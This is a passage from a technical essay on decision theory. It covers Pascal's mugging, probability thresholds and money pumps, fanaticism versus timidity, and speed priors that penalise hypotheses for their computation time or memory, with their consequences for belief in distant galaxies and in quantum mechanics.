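| 3 to 100 | $0 | $10 | $1 |

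When the agent compares A with B, numbers 1 and 2 form a single state with a probability of 2%, so A is worth $20 and beats B. When it compares B with C, number 1 is a separate state with a probability of 1%, which the agent ignores, so B is worth $10 and beats C, which is worth $1. When it compares A with C, numbers 1 and 2 are separate states and the agent ignores both, so A is worth nothing and C, worth $1, beats it. The agent therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If it held A, it would pay a little to exchange A for C, a little more to exchange C for B, and a little more to exchange B for A again.

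Comparing all three options at once avoids the circle, because the agent ignores numbers 1 and 2 throughout and chooses B. But if C is unavailable, the agent chooses A, so adding an option it does not want changes its choice from A to B.

An agent could first discard every dominated option, then apply the threshold to the rest. Kosonen finds this ad hoc, though some may accept the extra complexity. Monton replies that expected utility theory also fails to favour an option whose better result occurs only in a possible state with probability zero. Capping improbable gains or cutting the tails is a better solution. Both rules give A and B equal values in the first example, and the tie-breaker then selects B.

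### Paying for what was free

The more successful versions still violate Independence, the axiom that improving part of a gamble improves the whole. In Kosonen's example, which uses a 2% threshold and the rule that caps improbable gains and losses, the agent would rather have nothing than flip a coin to win $1 or lose $1,000,000.

Now suppose the agent has a 98% chance of receiving $1 and a 2% chance of having to flip the coin. The million-dollar loss has a probability of only 1%, so the agent ignores it and values the package at 99 cents. Without the coin flip, the package would be worth only 98 cents, so the agent prefers to keep the flip, however large the possible loss.

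An exploiter can use this preference as a money pump, a series of offers that leads the agent to a sure loss:

1. The agent starts with the package that includes the coin flip. If the 2% case arises, it will be able to exchange the flip for nothing, free of charge.
2. The agent knows that it would make the exchange, so it values its position at 98 cents.
3. The exploiter offers to cancel the exchange in advance for half a cent. The agent accepts, because the package without the exchange is worth 99 cents to it.

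The agent now has the package it started with, minus half a cent that it could have kept by refusing both offers. Capping and tail-cutting both fail in this way, and Kosonen finds that the versions that drop improbable outcomes or states also violate Independence.

One way to avoid the payment is resolute choice, which means adopting a plan and following it unless something unexpected happens. A resolute agent can plan to refuse both offers, keeping the original package and paying nothing. But if the 2% case arises, it has to flip the coin and either win $1 or lose $1,000,000, even though it would now prefer the free exchange. The loss could be any size, because the agent ignored it when making the plan. Kosonen considers the results of combining resolute choice with a threshold untenable.

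A second money pump exploits the jump in value at the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 10,000 and a ticket has exactly that chance of winning $1 million, so the agent values it at $100. If the ticket also has a one in a billion chance of being void, the probability of winning falls just below the threshold and the ticket becomes nearly worthless to the agent. The agent would pay almost $100 to remove this risk, whereas an expected-value maximiser would pay only a ten-millionth of a dollar. Kosonen considers this less serious, because the agent at least gets a slightly higher chance of winning.

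In *Probability discounting and money pumps*, Kosonen (2024) concludes that the Independence money pump makes ignoring small probabilities less plausible. An agent may never meet anyone who would exploit it this way, but the philosopher David Lewis answered a similar objection to betting arguments by saying that the vulnerability matters because it reveals contradictory opinions about the same transaction.

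### Where to put the threshold

Buffon's threshold is about 200 billion times as high as Monton's, and neither follows from a principle that would rule out the other. Kosonen notes that letting each person choose a threshold, as Monton does, may suit personal decisions but seems less suitable in ethics, where the question is which option is better.

Any exact threshold also has strange consequences. Beckstead and Thomas compare two gambles. The first would create 10⁸⁰ lives, with a probability a trillionth of a percent below the threshold. The second would create one life, with a probability two trillionths of a percent higher than the first. Under tail discounting, the first gamble is no better than the second. Perhaps the best available reply is that the threshold is vague, which would make such comparisons indeterminate instead of absurdly precise.

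Another proposal drops the probability threshold and has the agent ignore whatever it knows will not happen. Kosonen tests this with two lottery tickets. Ticket A pays a fortune for seven correct numbers, and ticket B pays a modest prize for at least five. Suppose you own B, and you know that A will lose but not that B will. If you get five numbers right, someone will offer you A in exchange for B. You would accept, since you would no longer know that A will lose. But you now consider A worthless, so you would pay to prevent the offer, even though you could keep B for free by declining it.

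### The devil's deals

Beckstead and Thomas argue that the difficulty is not limited to thresholds. In their example, you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the payoff by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each seems well worth it. After 50,000 trades, you have a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, so you will almost certainly die that night.

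There are three ways to respond:

- A reckless theory accepts the final ticket. For any certain payoff and any positive probability, however small, it prefers a gamble with that probability if the prize is large enough.
- A timid theory rejects one of the trades. At some point, it allows a slight drop in probability to outweigh any increase in the payoff, however large.
- An intransitive theory accepts every trade but denies that the last ticket is better than the first. It can prefer B to A and C to B without preferring C to A.

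The general argument starts with any certain payoff and any small probability p. If a theory is not timid, a large enough increase in payoff can compensate for each slight drop in probability. A finite number of these drops takes the probability from 1 to p. The probability cannot stay above some limit higher than p, because one more slight drop would reach that limit and another would pass it. If the theory is also transitive, it prefers the final gamble to the original certain payoff, which makes it reckless.

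An agent that ignores probabilities below a threshold is timid, but it may accept thousands of trades before it stops. With Buffon's threshold, it accepts 9,205 trades and ends with a 1 in 10,000 chance of living at all. With Monton's, it accepts 35,214 trades and ends with a chance of about 1 in 2 quadrillion. It would choose the same tickets if the devil showed it the whole list at once.

Timidity also causes problems far from the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas describe a machine that has a 10% chance of being activated and saves 1,000 lives if it is. A new design saves 10,000 lives when activated, but it fails 1% of the time and then saves only 999. Each further design multiplies the main payoff by ten and saves one fewer life when it fails. Every change seems a clear improvement. After 1,000 changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and saves nobody if it fails. A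 timid theory may have to rank this below the original 10% chance of saving 1,000. It must then either imply that one of the changes is not an improvement or violate transitivity.

A timid agent's preferences can also depend on events it cannot influence. Suppose it can create either a huge number of lives with probability p or far fewer with a much smaller probability q. The first option is clearly better. Then suppose that another galaxy, which the agent cannot affect, will contain the smaller number of lives in exactly the cases where the first option would succeed. Counting both galaxies, the second option gives a p + q chance of at least the smaller number of lives, and the first gives only p. For some values of these numbers, a timid agent no longer prefers the first option.

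### The case for fanaticism

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defends recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. Kosonen bases a closely related argument on stochastic dominance, which also underlies Tarsney's rule, and on separability, the principle that events the agent cannot affect should not change how it ranks its options.

Suppose a safe option creates one happy life and a risky option has a 10% chance of creating 11. On a distant planet, there is a 10% chance of no happy lives and a 9% chance each of exactly 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. The risky option succeeds exactly when the distant planet has none. The combined totals are then:

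- With the safe option, there is a 10% chance of one life and a 9% chance each of 2 to 11.
- With the risky option, there is a 10% chance of 11 lives and a 9% chance each of 1 to 10.

The risky option differs only in moving one percentage point of probability from a total of one life to a total of 11, so it dominates. By separability, the distant planet is irrelevant, so the risky option must also be better by itself. The same construction works for a one in a million chance, with a prize of just over a million lives, and for any smaller probability.

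Another of Wilkinson's arguments uses background value, meaning value elsewhere, that does not depend on whether the gamble succeeds. If this value is uncertain enough, adding it to both options makes the risky one dominant, and therefore better. If the risky option would not be better whatever the agent learned the background value to be, it seems that it cannot be better before the agent learns it. So there must be some fixed background value with which the risky option is better. A fixed amount of value elsewhere should not affect the comparison, so the risky option is better without it too. Wilkinson's further principles therefore require an agent to accept long shots that Tarsney's rule alone would let it refuse.

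Beckstead and Thomas give some reason to distrust the intuition against recklessness. People find enormous payoffs hard to grasp, and in any realistic case they would also suspect a trick or an error in their own reasoning.

### Replies to the fanatic

Jeffrey Russell shows that stochastic dominance and separability contradict each other when gambles can have infinitely many outcomes. Kosonen sets out the proof with two versions of the St. Petersburg game. One creates 2ⁿ happy lives after n flips, and the other creates 2ⁿ − 1. The first is better by dominance so, by separability, playing it both here and in a distant galaxy must be better than playing the second in both places.

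Now suppose the same flips decide both copies of the first game, for a total of 2ⁿ⁺¹ lives. For the second game, we also flip a penny. If it lands heads, the game here creates one life and the distant one creates 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1. If it lands tails, the two results swap. Each copy still has a 1/2 chance of creating one life, a 1/4 chance of three, a 1/8 chance of seven and so on. The total is again 2ⁿ⁺¹ in every case, so the two pairs of games must be equally good. A fanatic could apply separability only to gambles with finitely many outcomes, but Russell asks what would justify that restriction.

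Wilkinson's second argument has a similar weakness. A version of the St. Petersburg game that always creates one extra life is better than the ordinary game by dominance. But a fanatic would prefer a new play of the ordinary game to any result of the improved one, because every result creates a finite number of lives. By Wilkinson's principle about asking questions, the improved game therefore cannot be better beforehand. If fanaticism is true, two of the principles he uses to prove it are inconsistent.

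A fanatic who keeps dominance and gives up the other principle is also vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose it holds the improved game and knows that, after seeing the result, it will pay $100 to exchange that result for the ordinary game. It would pay $50 beforehand to prevent the exchange, although it could have kept the improved game for free by refusing every offer. Vulnerability to a money pump is therefore not by itself a reason to prefer recklessness to a threshold.

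Recklessness also makes an agent obsessed with infinite payoffs. If it prefers a tiny chance of a long enough finite life to any certain reward, it must also prefer the same chance of an infinite life to that reward. Even finite stakes can dominate everyday decisions. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger warns Pascal that driving to one grocery shop slightly raises the risk of hitting a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal answers that the other shop's bright orange branding might provoke a future leader into a rash decision. He hopes that such possibilities cancel out, but as in the original mugging, they would have to cancel exactly.

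Kosonen considers the debate over fanaticism inconclusive, because both sides have to give up principles that seem compelling. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel instead argues from Beckstead and Thomas's paradox that people can sometimes set decision theory aside without being irrational, especially when values are huge. On this view, a person may keep the year of life and send the devil away, but an agent that needs a rule still doesn't have one. Any rule for when to stop trading that ranks every ticket must itself be reckless, timid or intransitive.

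## Penalising hypotheses that take much time or memory to compute

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky floated a penalty on time and memory. This would change the agent's probabilities, whereas a probability threshold changes how the agent uses them to choose. A program that simulates 3↑↑↑↑3 people has to run for at least 3↑↑↑↑3 steps, however short the program is. If the prior fell as runtime rose, a bigger threat would automatically be less probable.

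An agent with such a prior still maximises expected utility, so it satisfies Independence and avoids the money pumps that Kosonen built against thresholds. The difficulty is how steeply a hypothesis's weight has to fall, and with what quantity.

### Length plus the logarithm of runtime

The usual starting point is Kt complexity, which *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) traces to a 1984 paper by the computer scientist Leonid Levin. In the notation used above for program length, it is

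Kt(x) = the minimum over all programs p that print x of |p| + log₂ t(p, x),

where t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print the string x on some fixed universal computer. Doubling the runtime costs as much as adding one bit to the program. A 40-bit program that prints x in 1,024 steps has a total cost of 50, and a 30-bit program that needs 2⁴⁰ steps (about a trillion) has a total cost of 70. Kolmogorov complexity favours the shorter program, and Kt complexity favours the faster one.

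The two busy beaver machines differ far more on this measure than on length. The five-rule machine scores about 71.5. For the six-rule champion, the logarithm of the runtime alone is a tower of twos one layer shorter than the runtime.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) notes that Kt complexity is computable because it limits the resources a program may use. If a program that prints a string x has a Kt value of 50, any better program must be shorter than 50 bits and finish in fewer than 2⁵⁰ steps, so there are finitely many candidates and each can be tested in finite time. Kolmogorov complexity has no time limit, so a shorter program that is still running can't be ruled out just because it has run for a long time, since it might yet print x.

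### Two speed priors

Jürgen Schmidhuber turned this measure into a prior in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* and presented it again in a separate paper in 2002. He began with a procedure called FAST, which runs programs in phases. In phase i, it runs every program p of up to i bits for 2^(i − |p|) steps, where |p| is the program's length in bits. The 40-bit program above gets its 1,024 steps in phase 50, and the 30-bit program gets its trillion steps in phase 70, so the phase in which a program first succeeds is its Kt cost, rounded up.

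Each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before, so Schmidhuber gives it half the weight. The speed prior of a string x is the sum over all phases i of 2^(−i) times the sum of 2^(−|p|) over the programs that print x in that phase. He also describes it as a random experiment:

1. Flip a coin until it lands heads. If that takes i flips, the computer has a budget of 2ⁱ steps.
2. Run the computer, and flip a coin for each bit of program it asks to read.
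3. Halve the budget whenever it reads a bit, and stop when the budget runs out.

In Schmidhuber's words, this makes "twice the computation time half as likely".

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, rewrote Schmidhuber's prior in a form that is easier to compare with Solomonoff's. Up to a constant factor, a program's contribution is 2^(−2|p|)/t(p, x). The length counts twice because each bit has to come up correctly in the coin flips and also halves the budget. Their own variant counts it once:

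S(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x),

where the sum runs over all programs that print a string beginning with x. This is the Solomonoff prior with each program's weight divided by its runtime.

### Why slow strings have little weight

Filan and colleagues prove that under their variant, the strings that no program can compute within t steps have a total weight of at most 1/t. Schmidhuber had made the same property the basic postulate of his prior.

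The proof replaces each string that needs more than t steps with its shortest beginning that still needs more than t steps. No string in the resulting collection is the beginning of another. Every program p that prints one of these strings runs for more than t steps, so its weight is less than 2^(−|p|)/t. It remains to show that the terms 2^(−|p|) add up to at most 1.

The computer reads its program one bit at a time and cannot erase what it has printed, so no program in this sum is the beginning of another. A series of coin flips can therefore start with at most one of them. Each program p comes up with probability 2^(−|p|), and these probabilities add up to at most 1 because the events exclude one another (Kraft's inequality). The total weight is therefore at most 1/t. All the strings that take more than a trillion steps together get at most a trillionth of the weight, however many there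 are and however short their programs.

Both speed priors also favour fast explanations more strongly as data accumulate. If a 20-bit program can print the first n symbols of a sequence in n steps, then all the programs that need at least n² steps have a combined weight of at most 2²⁰/n times that program's weight. After a billion symbols, this bound is about a thousandth.

### What the penalty does to a mugger

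If each life takes at least one step to simulate, a program of ℓ bits that simulates and kills N people and then halts has a runtime of at least N, so its weight is at most 2^(−ℓ)/N. Multiplying this weight by N gives at most 2^(−ℓ) expected deaths, whatever N is. Specifying a larger N usually requires a longer program, which lowers this bound.

The same step works for the whole sum. If no outcome is worth more than c units of utility per step of runtime, each halting program contributes at most c × 2^(−ℓ), and by Kraft's inequality all of them together contribute at most c. A runtime penalty can therefore restore convergence for an unbounded utility function, which De Blanc's first theorem left open, provided that utility grows no faster than runtime.

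These are weights before any evidence. An agent facing a mugger compares the threat with the ordinary explanation, that the man is lying, and the ordinary world takes time to compute as well. Let its runtime be T, and suppose the mugger's story adds k bits to the program and N steps to the run. The odds of the story against the ordinary explanation are then

2^(−k) × T/(T + N).

Multiplying this by N gives the expected number of deaths, which approaches 2^(−k) × T as N grows but never exceeds it. If the ordinary world takes a googol steps and the story takes 400 extra bits, the expected number of deaths is below 4 × 10⁻²¹, whether the mugger names 10²⁰⁰ people or 3↑↑↑↑3. Under the Solomonoff prior, a threat to 10²⁰⁰ people would mean about 4 × 10⁷⁹ expected deaths.

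The penalty barely affects payoffs well below T, because T/(T + N) is then close to 1. It hardly reduces the weight of the 10¹⁸ happy days that Bostrom's mugger offers, so a penalty on program length has to do that. The agent still insures its house, since a world in which the house burns down takes about as long to compute as one in which it doesn't. Real dangers to billions of people keep nearly all their weight for the same reason.

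Time discounting fails against an operator who runs all the simulated lives at once on a fast computer. A runtime penalty avoids this weakness because it depends on the number of steps taken by the universal computer that defines the prior. Simulating a googol lives takes at least a googol steps on that computer, even if the lives run in parallel and finish quickly by the operator's clock.

The derivation needs a limit on the utility of a single step. Suppose an agent wants the largest possible number on its screen. A program can print an n-digit number in roughly n steps, and that number is around 10ⁿ, so dividing by n barely reduces it. A mugger who threatens one person with a harm of 3↑↑↑↑3 units of utility also escapes the penalty, if the utility function allows that much harm in one short life. A program that simulates a single death and stores a note to count it 3↑↑↑↑3 times escapes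 it too, if the agent accepts the note as that many deaths.

### Worlds that may stop partway

The derivation has a further gap, because t(p, x) in the formula of Filan and colleagues covers only the time needed to print x. A program could print everything the agent has seen and then kill the 3↑↑↑↑3 people without lowering its weight. To close this gap, the agent has to penalise each hypothesis for its entire running time, but then a world that never halts has a weight of zero.

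Schmidhuber's coin-flipping procedure handles endless programs by giving them a finite budget of steps and stopping them when it runs out. An agent that treats this cutoff as a real chance that the world will stop partway faces a St. Petersburg game in which the prizes are steps. Suppose an endless program creates one happy life per step. Each doubling of the budget is half as likely and allows twice as many lives, so every possible budget adds the same amount to the expected total, which is therefore infinite. Schmidhuber notes that the procedure's expected runtime is also unbounded.

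The penalty also affects finite threats. If the killing proceeds one step at a time until either the victims or the budget runs out, expected deaths grow in proportion to log₂ N. This logarithm is only about 332 for a googol of people, but for 3↑↑↑↑3 people it is too large to comprehend, so the agent still gives in to the mugger.

Utility that grows slightly more slowly than runtime avoids this. If a run of t steps is worth t^0.9, then a budget of 2ⁱ contributes at most 2^(−i) × 2^(0.9i) = 2^(−0.1i), and these terms sum to about 14. So a penalty of 1/t is just strong enough for hypotheses that halt and are true or false only as a whole, but just too weak for worlds that can stop at any point.

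### A chance of failure at every step

A stronger rule supposes that each step of a computation has the same small probability, 1/R, of ending it. A program that needs t steps then has the weight

2^(−|p|) × (1 − 1/R)ᵗ,

which is close to 2^(−|p|) × e^(−t/R). This is exponential discounting with γ = 1 − 1/R, applied to steps of computation and not to dates.

The expected number of deaths in a threat against N people is now at most 2^(−|p|) × N × e^(−N/R). This bound is largest when N equals R and then falls quickly. At N = 1000R, the last factor is about 10⁻⁴³⁴. A mugger who names a larger number gains almost nothing under the milder penalty, and under this one he weakens his threat if the number is above R. Worlds that never end aren't a problem either, because a program that creates one life per step creates fewer than R lives on average before it fails. Even utility that grows as the square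 or the tenth power of runtime is not a problem, since the exponential outweighs any fixed power.

An agent can also compute this prior as accurately as needed. Programs that run for more than R × ln(1/B) steps have a total weight of at most B. If R is a million and B is a thousandth, this limit is about 6.9 million steps. Reading each bit of a program takes a step, so programs that stay within the limit also have a maximum length, and the agent has only finitely many of them to try.

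Someone has to choose the value of R. Hutter's complaint that every damping introduces a time-scale applies to R as much as to a discount rate, whereas the speed priors add a one-bit penalty for each doubling of runtime at every scale. It is also hard to see how an agent could know R for certain. If it spreads its belief over failure rates as the agent with an unknown yearly hazard did, a computation's chance of surviving t steps is again 1/(1 + t). This brings back the mild penalty of the speed priors and its trouble with endless worlds.

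Some existing measures are very severe versions of this rule. *A Circuit Complexity Formulation of Algorithmic Information Theory* (2023) describes Eric Allender's KT complexity, which adds the runtime itself, rather than its logarithm, to the program length. A prior that halves a string's weight for each unit of KT would halve it with every step, as if R were 2. Allender softens this by requiring only that the program produce any one bit of the string when given its position, so a long string need not have high KT complexity. The 2023 paper itself proposes drawing random circuits instead of random programs. A circuit has no loops, so a very long computation needs a large circuit and can no longer have a short description.

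### Why a mild memory penalty fails

Penalising memory seems equally natural. The forum essay *Pascal’s Mugging, Finite or Unbounded Resources?* argues that a world of n people needs memory of size n to record even one moment, and that its prior should therefore be 1/n or lower. With that prior, the mugger's number would cancel out, as it does with a runtime penalty.

The argument holds only if everyone is alive at once. A computer with s bits of memory can be in about 2ˢ different states. If it returned to an earlier state, it would repeat itself forever, so a program that halts can run for at most about 2ˢ steps. A program that counts upwards comes close to that limit. The computer can therefore simulate many lives one at a time, erasing each one and adding 1 to a counter before it begins the next.

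Suppose that simulating one life takes 10²⁰ bits of memory. Simulating a googol lives in succession needs only 333 more bits, for a counter. A prior that divides a program's weight by its memory would therefore penalise the two programs almost equally, although one has a googol times as many lives. For a googolplex of lives, the counter grows to about 3.3 googols of bits. The penalty is then noticeable, but dividing a googolplex by a few googols leaves practically a googolplex.

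The lives need not be copies of one another. A commenter on the essay pointed out that a short program can run through every possible input, using the counter to supply them, so that each life starts from different conditions. The essay's author replied that n different people still require a machine with n bits of complexity. But Kolmogorov complexity measures the shortest program for the whole collection, and a program that goes through all the cases is shorter than one that picks out a particular case.

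The memory penalty has to be exponential to work. If each extra bit of memory halves a program's weight, the 333-bit counter divides that weight by more than a googol, which offsets the googol of lives. In general, s bits of memory allow a program to run for about 2ˢ steps, and the penalty divides its weight by 2ˢ. An extra bit of memory then counts as much against a hypothesis as an extra bit of program length.

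*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) uses an adjustable memory penalty for another purpose. Its agent, BoMAI, is meant to pursue its reward without seeking influence over the outside world. The paper proves that with a suitable penalty, the agent will probably come to exclude models of the world that use a lot of memory. This makes the agent unambitious only if the models that would lead it to seek such influence need more memory than the harmless ones, which the paper assumes.

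An agent that already penalises runtime gains little from a separate memory penalty. A program can fill only a few new memory cells per step, so computing a world that needs a googol cells also takes roughly a googol steps. But a program can run for a very long time while using little memory, as the counter example shows.

### Reasons to adopt a speed prior

So far, the only reason given for penalising runtime is that it stops the mugger. Schmidhuber had arrived at the idea for reasons unrelated to extreme payoffs. He objected that the Solomonoff prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, and that this does not match the ordinary idea of simplicity. A string's Solomonoff weight is the limit of its weight under FAST as the number of phases goes to infinity, so anyone who uses the Solomonoff prior in effect assumes that whatever generated the data had unlimited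 time.

He then imagines a "Great Programmer" who wants to run every computable universe and has large but limited resources. The programmer could list all strings in order of length, but a row of 100 ones would then appear only after about 10³⁰ other strings. FAST produces each universe as quickly as that universe's fastest program, apart from a constant factor, so a sensible programmer would choose it. Observers inside one of these universes do not know which phase of FAST they are in. Schmidhuber thinks they should give each phase a probability inversely proportional to the resources it takes, which makes later phases less likely.

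Even if we assume that the programmer exists, the argument supports only a penalty of some kind. Weights that fell with the square of the runtime would fit limited resources equally well and would also remove the difficulty with endless worlds. In a later lecture, Serious Science's *Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber appeals to everyday experience instead. He says that most of the data on a personal computer took microseconds to generate, some took seconds, a few files took hours and very few took days. This is a fair description of how people use their computers, but people avoid jobs they would have to wait for, and short computations need not be similarly common in the process behind the physical world.

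Computability is a more solid advantage. No algorithm can compute the Solomonoff prior, but Filan and colleagues show that an algorithm can approximate Schmidhuber's prior as closely as desired in time that grows exponentially with the length of the data. Their own variant takes doubly exponential time, because long programs that run quickly keep more of their weight and the algorithm has to check more of them. If some program can generate the data in polynomial time (no faster growth than a fixed power of the length), the time needed falls to polynomial for Schmidhuber's prior and exponential for theirs.

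Neither prior is computable in polynomial time in general. If either were, a fast program could generate a sequence by always choosing the next symbol with the lower probability under that prior. Because a fast program generates the sequence, the prior's predictions should soon become accurate. But those predictions would be wrong at every symbol, which is a contradiction.

The 2016 paper's main result is that a speed prior can still learn. The simplest case is a sequence that some program p generates deterministically. An agent that always predicts the symbol with the greater weight makes an error only when the actual symbol had at most half of the weight, so each error at least halves the weight of the sequence so far. That weight is never less than p's contribution, 2^(−|p|)/t, where t is the time p needs to print the symbols so far. The number of errors is therefore at most |p| + log₂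 t, the Kt cost of the program.

For a 1,000-bit program that takes n³ steps to print n symbols, this means at most about 1,060 errors in the first million symbols and 1,090 in the first billion. The same argument gives the Solomonoff prior a limit of 1,000 errors, so ignoring runtime would lower the limit by fewer than 100 errors over the first billion symbols. For this program, the limit for Schmidhuber's prior also grows logarithmically, though it counts the program's length twice.

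For data with a random element, Filan and colleagues compare their predictor with one that knows the true probabilities. They prove that if some polynomial-time method can estimate those probabilities to within a constant factor, the extra loss over n symbols is at most proportional to √(n log n), so the average extra loss per symbol shrinks to zero. They could not prove this for Schmidhuber's prior and suspect that it is false. A record of n fair coin flips typically has no program much shorter than n bits. Schmidhuber's prior counts that length twice, so it gives the record a weight of around 2^(−2n). The true probability is 2^(−n), so the shortfall grows with every flip.

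An older method, published by Vladimir Vovk in 1989, predicts similar data and runs in polynomial time, but its user has to choose in advance which polynomial limits the runtime. The 2016 prior covers every polynomial at once. The theorem guarantees nothing for sequences that take exponential time to generate. If printing n symbols takes t = 2ⁿ steps, then log₂ t equals n, and the agent could get all n wrong without contradicting the theorem.

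## What goes wrong when costly hypotheses count as improbable

A runtime penalty changes an agent's beliefs about everything, including matters unrelated to muggers. When Yudkowsky raised the idea in *Pascal's Mugging*, he added, "This is a hack that solves the problem, but is it true?" If explanations that need more computing resources are less likely, perhaps he should think that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, because that would take less memory to compute. Perhaps he should even think that the universe is a coarse simulation of his own mind, which would take exponentially less computation than real quantum physics.

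### Painted skies and coarse minds

The speed priors divide a program's weight by its runtime, so each doubling of runtime halves its weight, a penalty of one bit. Suppose for now that physics is classical and that the computation needed to simulate matter is proportional to the number of atoms. The visible universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms and the Earth about 10⁵⁰, so a program that computes only the Earth runs about 10³⁰ times faster, an advantage of about 100 bits. But this program must also generate a fake sky, with spectra, exploding stars and bent starlight that agree with the physics people measure on Earth. It has greater weight than the full simulation only if the extra instructions for that sky fit into 100 bits, or about 13 bytes. They would surely need more, so the agent continues to believe that galaxies exist.

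The coarse mind has a bigger advantage. If a lifetime of one mind takes 10²⁵ steps and the whole physical world takes 10¹⁰⁰, the mind's advantage is about 249 bits. A commenter on a later post by Yudkowsky adds that the physical hypothesis must also specify where in the universe the observer is, and picking out one atom among 10⁸⁰ takes another 266 bits. The mind-only program can therefore be about 64 bytes longer than the laws of physics before it becomes the less probable hypothesis. In that space it would have to store a mind, with its memories, and a rule for generating a lifetime of consistent perceptions.

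Steeper penalties do produce the beliefs Yudkowsky feared. A memory penalty strong enough to stop the mugger halves a program's weight for each extra bit. If recording an atom takes one bit, the painted backdrop has an advantage of nearly 10⁸⁰ bits. The backdrop program could store every photograph anyone has ever taken of the sky and still have far more weight than a program that models real galaxies, so no telescope could convince this agent that the galaxies are real.

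### Things nobody can observe

Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *Belief in the Implied Invisible* that Occam's razor should count the laws of a hypothesis and ignore the amount of matter that obeys them. A program has to describe the behaviour of quarks only once, however many galaxies they form. Reality has repeatedly turned out to be bigger than people thought, so a razor that penalised size would have been wrong again and again.

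Yudkowsky's main example is a photon sent into empty space. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, the photon will eventually be too far away for anyone here to interact with it again. Yudkowsky still believes that it exists, because its existence follows from simple equations that the evidence supports. He calls this "belief in the implied invisible". A hypothesis in which the photon vanishes at that point would need an extra law, which would make the program longer.

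Under a runtime penalty, a program with an extra law that deletes whatever has gone out of reach may be more probable than one without it, because it has less to compute. If the law takes 100 bits to state, it has to make the program about 10³⁰ times faster to offset its added length. Deleting a photon saves almost nothing, and if physics is classical, deleting every galaxy except our own makes the program only about 10¹² times faster, which offsets about 40 bits. Under a mild penalty, the program that keeps the photon therefore remains more probable.

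The question can affect what an agent does. Yudkowsky imagines a spaceship that leaves for a distant supercluster at nearly the speed of light. By the time its passengers set up a colony, no message from them could reach Earth. An agent that believes in the deletion rule would expect the ship to disappear on the way and would see no point in launching it. No observation could correct this belief, since both hypotheses predict the same perceptions for everyone on Earth.

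Penalizing only the computations that affect what the agent sees would exempt the colonists, but it would also exempt the mugger's victims, who live outside our world and whom the agent will never see either, so a penalty that applies to the victims also applies to the colonists.

Another commenter suggested a much smaller penalty for memory, based on the iterated logarithm, which is the number of times you must take the logarithm of a number to get 1 or less. In base 2 this is 5 for both 10⁵⁰ and 10⁸⁰, so the penalty would give the agent no reason to doubt the galaxies. But it would not stop a mugger, because even for 3↑↑↑3 bits of memory the iterated logarithm is only about 7.6 trillion, and dividing 3↑↑↑3 by that makes no noticeable difference.

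### The price of quantum mechanics

Real physics is quantum mechanical, so simulating it takes far more computation. A particle with two possible states, such as an electron whose spin points up or down, can also be in a superposition of both. Describing n such particles together generally takes 2ⁿ numbers, called amplitudes, one for each combination of states. A classical computer that simulates the particles directly must update every amplitude at each step. For 300 particles, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ amplitudes, more than the atoms in the visible universe. Nobody knows a classical method that avoids this exponential growth in every case.

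Under a mild runtime penalty, evidence can still make quantum mechanics plausible for a system of a few hundred particles, contrary to Yudkowsky's claim that such a penalty makes it implausible whatever evidence one could collect. A runtime of 2³⁰⁰ steps carries a penalty of 300 bits. If quantum mechanics predicts an observation with certainty and its best rival with a short runtime gives it a probability of 1/2, each such observation supplies one bit of evidence. It then takes 300 observations to restore even odds, and another 20 make the odds about a million to one in favor of quantum mechanics.

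Filan and colleagues' limit on prediction errors gives the same figure. For a deterministic sequence and a runtime of 2³⁰⁰, the agent can make about 300 extra mistakes, after which it predicts as well as if it had never doubted quantum mechanics.

Yudkowsky's claim holds for the universe as a whole. Simulating 10⁸⁰ particles directly takes about 2 to the power of 10⁸⁰ steps, which carries a penalty of 10⁸⁰ bits. Human eyes take in at most 2.5 × 10¹⁵ bits in 80 years, at a million bits a second. Even if every bit favoured quantum mechanics, together they could offset the penalty for only 2.5 × 10¹⁵ particles, and that many water molecules weigh less than a ten-millionth of a gram.

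The computation penalty also favors programs that delete distant matter. If half of the 10⁸⁰ particles have gone out of reach, a program that deletes them gains 5 × 10⁷⁹ bits. The agent then expects the colony ship to vanish once it is out of reach, and no possible evidence counts against this.

The stricter penalty, which gives each step a chance of 1/R of ending the computation, makes matters worse even for small systems. If R is a googol, the penalty for simulating 300 particles is practically zero. It rises to about 330,000 bits for 350 particles and about 4 × 10²⁰ bits for 400, which is more evidence than a lifetime of vision could provide. Such an agent could accept quantum mechanics for 300 particles but not for 400.

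### What a cheap rival has to reproduce

A penalty of 10⁸⁰ bits matters only if some hypothesis with a smaller penalty fits the observations. The obvious candidate is a world that follows quantum mechanics exactly in small systems and only approximately in large ones. Experiments on two entangled particles cannot refute it, since a classical program needs only four amplitudes to simulate them.

Physicists already use such approximations. *Quantum computing in the second quantum century*, a 2025 post on the physics blog Quantum Frontiers, mentions large-scale tensor-network simulations of the Fermi-Hubbard model, a simplified picture of materials that superconduct at high temperatures. Tensor networks save work when particles are only weakly entangled. The simulations become hard in more than one dimension, particularly when the particles are strongly entangled. An agent with a speed prior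 could therefore agree with physicists about most everyday matter but disagree about large, highly entangled systems, such as quantum computers.

Suppose someone builds a quantum computer with several thousand particles and uses it to factor very large numbers. The penalty for simulating the machine directly would be thousands of bits. But a simulated world could produce the same answers with far less computation by running the best classical factoring method whenever somebody switches on a quantum computer. If that method takes 2¹¹⁰ steps, the runtime penalty is only about 110 bits, plus the length of the rule. The agent would learn to expect correct factors while still rejecting the physics that produced them.

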